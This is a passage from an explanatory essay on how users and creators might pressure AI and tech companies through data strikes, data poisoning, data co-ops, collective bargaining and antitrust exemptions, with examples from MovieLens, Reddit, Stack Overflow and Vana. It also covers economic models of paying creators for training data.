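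People also have more to gain from abandoning a refusal as it gets closer to working. If nine of the ten dishwasher writers hold out for a share of the $1,000, the tenth can sell the developer everything it needs for $50. Some pledges take effect only once enough people have signed, like the shared break from TikTok that needed two-thirds of a university's students. Such a pledge protects people from refusing alone, but it doesn't stop the tenth writer from selling.

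### Withholding data, corrupting it or giving it to a rival

In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) describe three ways the public can pressure companies that depend on its data. One is a data strike, in which people withhold or delete their data. They may not have to leave the service to do this. For example, they can keep shopping on Amazon without rating anything, or browse with a tool that blocks tracking.

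People can also supply misleading data, which is known as data poisoning. A person who dislikes pop music might leave it playing in an empty room so that a streaming service wrongly infers that people like them enjoy it. Vincent and colleagues cite an experiment in which corrupting less than 1% of the training data noticeably changed a system's behaviour. But if the company spots the false data and removes it, the result is the same as an ordinary strike. Poisoning may also be illegal, and it can hurt other users. For example, someone who lies on a dating site to confuse its matching system wastes their matches' time.

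The remaining option is to give data to a competitor. It works best for small groups, because data that would hardly improve a large company's system can greatly improve a small one's. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, simulated this for film ratings, Pinterest activity, and the sorting of images and text. When 20% of users gave their data to a small rival, its system got at least 80% of the way to the best performance possible with everyone's data. In some cases, 5% of users were enough to get it halfway.

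Users don't have to quit the large company to do this, since both companies can hold the same data. But a better system may not win customers. Allcott and colleagues predicted that Bing would take very little of Google's market even if it had all of Google's data.

### A strike by film fans

In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated strikes against a film recommender. They used a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people on MovieLens, a recommendation site often used in research. They withheld some of each person's ratings from the system. If a person had given six of the withheld films at least four stars out of five, they counted how many of those six were among the system's top six predictions.

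| What users do | Share of liked films the system picks out |
|---|---|
| Everyone supplies data | 77.4% |
| 30% withhold their data but keep using the site | 76.7% |
| Everyone sees films ranked by average rating | 76.0% |
| 30% leave the site altogether | 53.9% |

The strike lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, half of the 1.4 points that personalisation had added. Personalisation had added so little partly because MovieLens users like most of the films they rate, so even a random list scores well. Vincent and colleagues argue that a small change in accuracy can be worth a lot of money, and cite Netflix, which valued its recommender at $1 billion.

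The boycott looks far more damaging because the measure counts everyone who leaves as a complete loss. If 30% left and the recommendations for everyone else stayed as good, the score would be about 54.2%. It fell to 53.9%, so the missing data accounts for only 0.3 points of the drop. A company should worry much more about losing its customers than about losing their data, but customers find it harder to leave than to stop rating films.

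A larger dataset also protects a company from a strike. When 30% of users went on strike, the benefit of personalisation fell by half in a system with one million ratings, but by 37% in one with 20 million. The loss for users who didn't strike fell from 25.4% of their benefit on the smaller system to 4.2% on the larger one. Most of the harm on the larger system fell on the strikers, who now saw the same generic list as a new user.

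When similar people withhold their data together, recommendations get worse for others like them more than for everyone else. When half of the women withheld their data, recommendations got 0.38% worse for the other women, compared with 0.09% for everyone else. The effect was even more concentrated when fans of horror films withheld theirs. A rival site for horror fans might then be able to win them over.

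A strike by 30% of users would be very hard to organise. Vincent and colleagues chose that figure because surveys found that 28% to 35% of people in Europe and the United States had taken part in a consumer protest, such as a boycott. But those people had joined different protests at different times.

### Old data in trained models

The simulated strikers deleted all their past ratings, and the company retrained its recommender without those ratings. Developers don't usually retrain a language model when someone opts out.

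Suppose a developer has nine years of forum posts and expects a tenth. If half the writers stop posting for the tenth year, the developer ends up with 5% less text than it expected. If they could also remove their old posts from its models, it would have 50% less. Under the earlier formula V = k × n^a, with a at 0.1, the value of the system would fall by 0.5% in the first case and 6.7% in the second.

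The formula understates the harm from a strike where information goes out of date quickly, as in news, but even there users may not notice the strike for months.

The law could make strikes more powerful by requiring developers to delete models as well as data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, made a company delete its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. Vincent and colleagues call it "data laundering" when a company deletes people's data but keeps what a model learned from it. Retraining a leading language model after every deletion request would be extremely expensive, so a general rule would probably have to let many requests wait until the next model is trained.

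### Bargaining through a representative

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that representatives should control access to data before developers get it. Prewitt works for RadicalxChange.

Vincent and colleagues argue that competition pushes the price of a product towards the cost of supplying one more unit, which for information is close to zero, so anyone who wants to earn money from information has to limit access to it. A large company can keep its data secret, but a freelance journalist has to publish her work to be read. As AI gets better at extracting value from public information, they expect more of the gains to go to those with the most money and computers, and less to the people who produce the information.

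At present, information is usually either a company's secret or open to everyone. Under the proposal, a trusted organisation would hold it for a large group and license it on agreed terms. Journalists, scientists or artists could form such organisations, and consumers could form them to license records of their chats with AI models. The terms could require developers to pay for the data, limit how they use it and report on that use. Members would also have to block other ways of getting the data, since no developer would pay for an archive it could scrape.

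Vincent and colleagues don't think regulation alone would be enough, because AI companies have political influence and governments struggle to coordinate across borders. They also doubt that free, openly available models would spread the benefits, since making money from such models still takes capital. They concede in a footnote that organised sellers could form a cartel of their own. If one body controlled all English-language journalism, for instance, it could charge a price that only the largest developers could pay.

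A data co-op is another kind of representative, owned by its members. Malchik and Feigenbaum (2022), in *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops*, compare it to a labour union. Their version charges dues and gives members software that moves intrusive websites further down their search results. If enough members used it, those sites would lose visitors until they removed their pop-ups or tracking. The co-op's leverage would come more from its members' attention than from their data. Members would also get better search results from the first day, so people would have a reason to join before the co-op was big enough to bargain.

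A union may not need many members if it recruits the right people. Jia and colleagues propose unions that form around a particular task. A developer that wants to improve speech recognition in a rare language, for example, might have to negotiate with most of the few thousand people who have recorded themselves speaking it. Those people would be far easier to organise than everyone who has used a search engine.

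### The farmers' exemption of 1922

In the United States, writers who agreed on a minimum price for their work might break antitrust law, which generally forbids independent sellers from fixing prices. RadicalxChange wants Congress to create a safe harbour, a narrow exemption that would let qualifying groups of rights holders bargain together with large AI developers. If the talks failed, an arbitrator would set binding terms.

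The precedent is the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which lets farmers sell through cooperatives without breaking antitrust law. Many farmers sold to a few buyers, so a ban on cooperation would have protected the buyers. The act also lets the Secretary of Agriculture step in if a cooperative raises prices too far, which is one way to deal with the risk of a cartel.

Farmers had an advantage over writers because a dairy that couldn't agree on a price with a milk cooperative would run out of milk. If a developer can't agree with a writers' union, it still has the writers' old work and may be able to copy their new work from the web. Permission to bargain is therefore worth much less to writers unless the developer needs a licence or has to go to arbitration.

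The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress consider letting "rights holders" negotiate compensation together without antitrust liability, but adds that such a law should not specify when or whether developers need a licence. The administration believes that training on copyrighted material is legal, though it wants the courts to decide. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed a brief in September supporting OpenAI in a copyright case. If the courts agree with the administration, a developer could turn down a joint offer from a union of rights holders and train on their work anyway.

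The framework doesn't mention users. The person who wrote the dishwasher post probably counts as a rights holder, since she owns the copyright, but Reddit can license the post without her. Copyright generally doesn't protect ordinary searches, clicks and star ratings, so the people who supply them would gain nothing from this exemption. The broader proposal by Vincent and colleagues covers these people.

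Congress has not passed an antitrust exemption for joint negotiation. The law firm Baker Botts warns in *White House publishes national policy framework for artificial intelligence* that such negotiation could raise antitrust concerns without one. A bill to give news publishers a similar exemption has cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee more than once but never reached a full Senate vote. In late November, Giella listed collective bargaining, compulsory licences and a right for creators to opt out among the options for the Congress that begins in January.

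### What data unions have paid their members

Existing data unions and co-ops are small. Driver's Seat, an American cooperative, gave ride-hailing drivers a free app to track their hours and earnings and sold combined data to city governments, as Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reports. According to the DRK Foundation, drivers would receive dividends once the co-op made a profit. The Platform Co-op Directory now lists it as having ten members and being in a phase of "reflection and introspection", with finding funding as its main challenge.

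Vana, a company that began as a class project at MIT, lets people upload their data and vote on its use. Developers propose a model and users decide whether to contribute to it, according to MIT's *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models*. When Vana launched a collective for Reddit users, Anna Kazlauskas, a Vana founder who also co-wrote *The Economics of AI Training Data*, described it as "a bit like a labor union for data" that could sell members' data or use it to negotiate with Reddit, The Block's *Paradigm-backed startup Vana launches DAO letting Reddit users control their personal data* reports. By Vana's count, more than 140,000 people contributed their Reddit data. That is about one for every 3,700 of Reddit's current weekly users, far too few to threaten its archive. Reddit still does not pay its writers.

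A collective of Spotify listeners on the same network did complete a sale. Vana's *Spotify Users Vote to Sell Their Data* announced that members had voted in June 2025 to license their listening data to an AI music company. Ars Technica later reported that the sale raised $55,000, or about $5 in digital tokens for each of roughly 10,000 members. Spotify objected that the collective was breaking its developer rules. A union that gets its data through a company's export tools depends partly on that company's cooperation.

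Le Monde's journalists have done much better than Reddit's writers. They receive 25% of the newspaper's AI revenue, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to union leverage. The journalists already had a union and a single employer to negotiate with, and Le Monde needs them to keep writing. Reddit's writers have none of these advantages.

### Protests at Reddit and Stack Overflow

Reddit's users have protested several times, but not usually to demand payment. In 2015 many unhappy users moved to rival sites such as Voat, which closed in 2020. Vincent and colleagues treat the move as an example of giving data to a competitor.

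In June 2023 the volunteers who run more than 8,000 Reddit communities closed them to the public, most for two days. They objected to new charges for outside software that connects to Reddit. The charges forced popular apps to shut down, and were intended partly to make AI developers pay for Reddit's data. Reddit made some exceptions, including for accessibility apps, but kept the charges and warned that it could replace volunteers who refused to reopen. Most communities soon reopened, and within a year Reddit was earning money from data licences.

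Two protests at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, had different results. In June 2023 some of its volunteer moderators went on strike because the company had told them to stop removing most answers they suspected AI had written. The strike ended in August, after the company negotiated a new policy with them. In May 2024 the site announced a deal to supply data to OpenAI, and some users tried to delete or deface their best answers. The site suspended some of them and restored the answers, which users had published under a licence they couldn't withdraw.

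The moderators were withholding work that the site needed every day, and Le Monde's journalists were in the same position. The people deleting answers were trying to take back work the site already had. A data union may therefore have more success bargaining over its members' future work than over their past work. That would help moderators and reporters more than the retired engineer, who has already written all his answers.

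### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

A common argument for paying contributors is that they will otherwise stop contributing. *Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) cites Stack Overflow as a warning sign, because people now read AI answers instead of helping to write public ones.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimated that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months. It compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. By the end of 2025, people were asking only a few thousand questions a month on Stack Overflow, down from about 200,000 at its peak a decade earlier. The site had been shrinking before ChatGPT,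 so AI doesn't account for the whole fall.

This is weak evidence that people stopped because nobody paid them. Stack Overflow never paid for answers, even when it was growing. The simplest explanation is that programmers with a problem now ask a chatbot, so there are few questions left to answer. Paying people for answers would do little to change that. Burtch, Lee and Chen found in 2024 that Reddit's programming communities had not declined in the same way, and suggested that people also went there for company.

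The loss could still be serious for AI developers. Any company can train its model on a public answer about a new programming language, while a private chat on the same subject helps only the company that runs the chatbot. Large developers may be able to replace Stack Overflow with their own users' chats, but a new company has no chats to learn from.

Volunteers also respond to things other than money. In a field experiment on the German-language Wikipedia, the economist Jana Gallus gave some new editors a symbolic award, and they were about 20% more likely than the others to keep editing the following month. Money matters more to people who write for a living, the group most models of the problem describe.

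### One buyer and many similar writers

A legal right to payment might not give creators enough reason to do good work. Farboodi and colleagues model an AI company that buys content from many creators, who choose how much effort to put in. In their model, even if creators have strong copyright and can negotiate at no cost, the resulting system's quality is exactly half of what would be best for everyone together.

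Part of the reason is monopsony, a market with only one buyer. Suppose a writer will spend one hour checking an article if paid $10 an hour, two hours if paid $20 an hour, and so on, and each hour is worth $60 to the developer. Six hours would be best for the two of them combined, but a developer with no rivals profits most by paying $30 an hour and getting three hours. Copyright doesn't solve this because the writer has nobody else to sell to.

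When writers produce similar work, each one's work is worth less to the developer. If other articles already contain most of what a new one would add, an hour of checking might be worth only $20 to the developer. The developer would then pay $10 and get one hour of checking, when two would be best. In the model, the price falls as creators' work becomes more alike, for the same reason that Ana and Ben sold their data so cheaply.

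Farboodi and colleagues find that the low price hurts original writers most. Writers who follow the crowd wouldn't put in much effort even in the best case, so a low price changes little for them. Original writers should put in a lot, but the low price cuts their effort almost in half. The researchers expect AI systems to get worse over time as original work disappears, though they haven't yet proved this.

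Their remedy is a body like ASCAP, which licenses songs on behalf of American composers and music publishers. The new body would charge developers a large fixed fee for access and a small fee for each use, so developers would have little reason to limit their use. It would also pay a bonus for original work, funded by a deduction from all members' earnings. If members could vote on the bonus, the majority, whose work is less original, might abolish it. The researchers describe the design as tentative, and it assumes the body knows how original each work is and what it cost to make.

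The most important assumption is that creators can't sell to readers and produce nothing unless developers pay them. That doesn't describe Wikipedia's editors, or a novelist who earns her living from bookshop sales. It fits better for a professional writer who has already lost her readers to AI and now has developers as her main customers.

### How payment could cost an illustrator her customers

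*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, similar to Shutterstock, that sells both creators' pictures and pictures from an AI system trained on them. The platform sets both prices. It has two creators, one better than the other, and each will leave if she can't cover her costs.

Suppose it costs the weaker illustrator $1,000 a year to stay on the platform, and she receives half the revenue from her pictures. If the platform pays nothing for training data, it has to make sure she sells at least $2,000 worth of pictures, or she will leave and take her data with her. It therefore keeps the price of human-made pictures low enough to attract buyers.

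Now suppose the law makes the platform share half of its AI revenue equally between the two creators. If that revenue is $6,000, each gets $1,500. The illustrator will stay even if she sells nothing, so the platform can raise the price of human-made pictures and send more customers to its AI.

| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Her income from selling pictures | $1,000 | $0 |
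| Her income from training data | $0 | $1,500 |
| Her cost of staying | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| What she has left | $0 | $500 |

In the model, the AI's quality and price are the same whether or not the platform pays for data, so the payment causes her to lose her customers. Both creators make more money, but buyers are worse off. As the AI improves, a platform that pays for data keeps raising the price of human-made pictures until the AI serves the whole market. A platform that doesn't pay leaves that price unchanged because it still relies on sales to keep creators on the platform.

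The result depends on two assumptions, that the illustrator can take her data with her if she leaves and that the platform's AI can't make money without creators' data. Luo and colleagues have in mind a training licence that expires or a platform that needs a steady supply of new pictures. If the AI has already learned all it needs from her work, the platform has no reason to protect her sales, even if it pays her. She would then lose her customers, and any payment would be her only income. The model is also of little use for understanding a company like Google or Anthropic, which trains on illustrators' pictures but doesn't set the prices illustrators charge.

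Payment can have the opposite effect when it depends on what people make. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform where creators choose between making something themselves and generating it with AI at no cost. Without intervention, most choose AI, which leads to too much content on some subjects and too little on others. If the platform pays extra for certain kinds of valuable content, more people make it by hand, and the platform's profit rises because its audience is happier. The platform doesn't have to detect which works came from AI. These payments reward new work, whereas in the model by Luo and colleagues an illustrator earns money for letting the AI learn from her pictures even if nobody buys them.

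An illustrators' union could take this into account when it bargains. If its members mainly wanted an income, they could accept the $1,500 each. If they wanted people to keep buying their pictures, they could offer to take less money for their data if the platform kept human-made pictures affordable.
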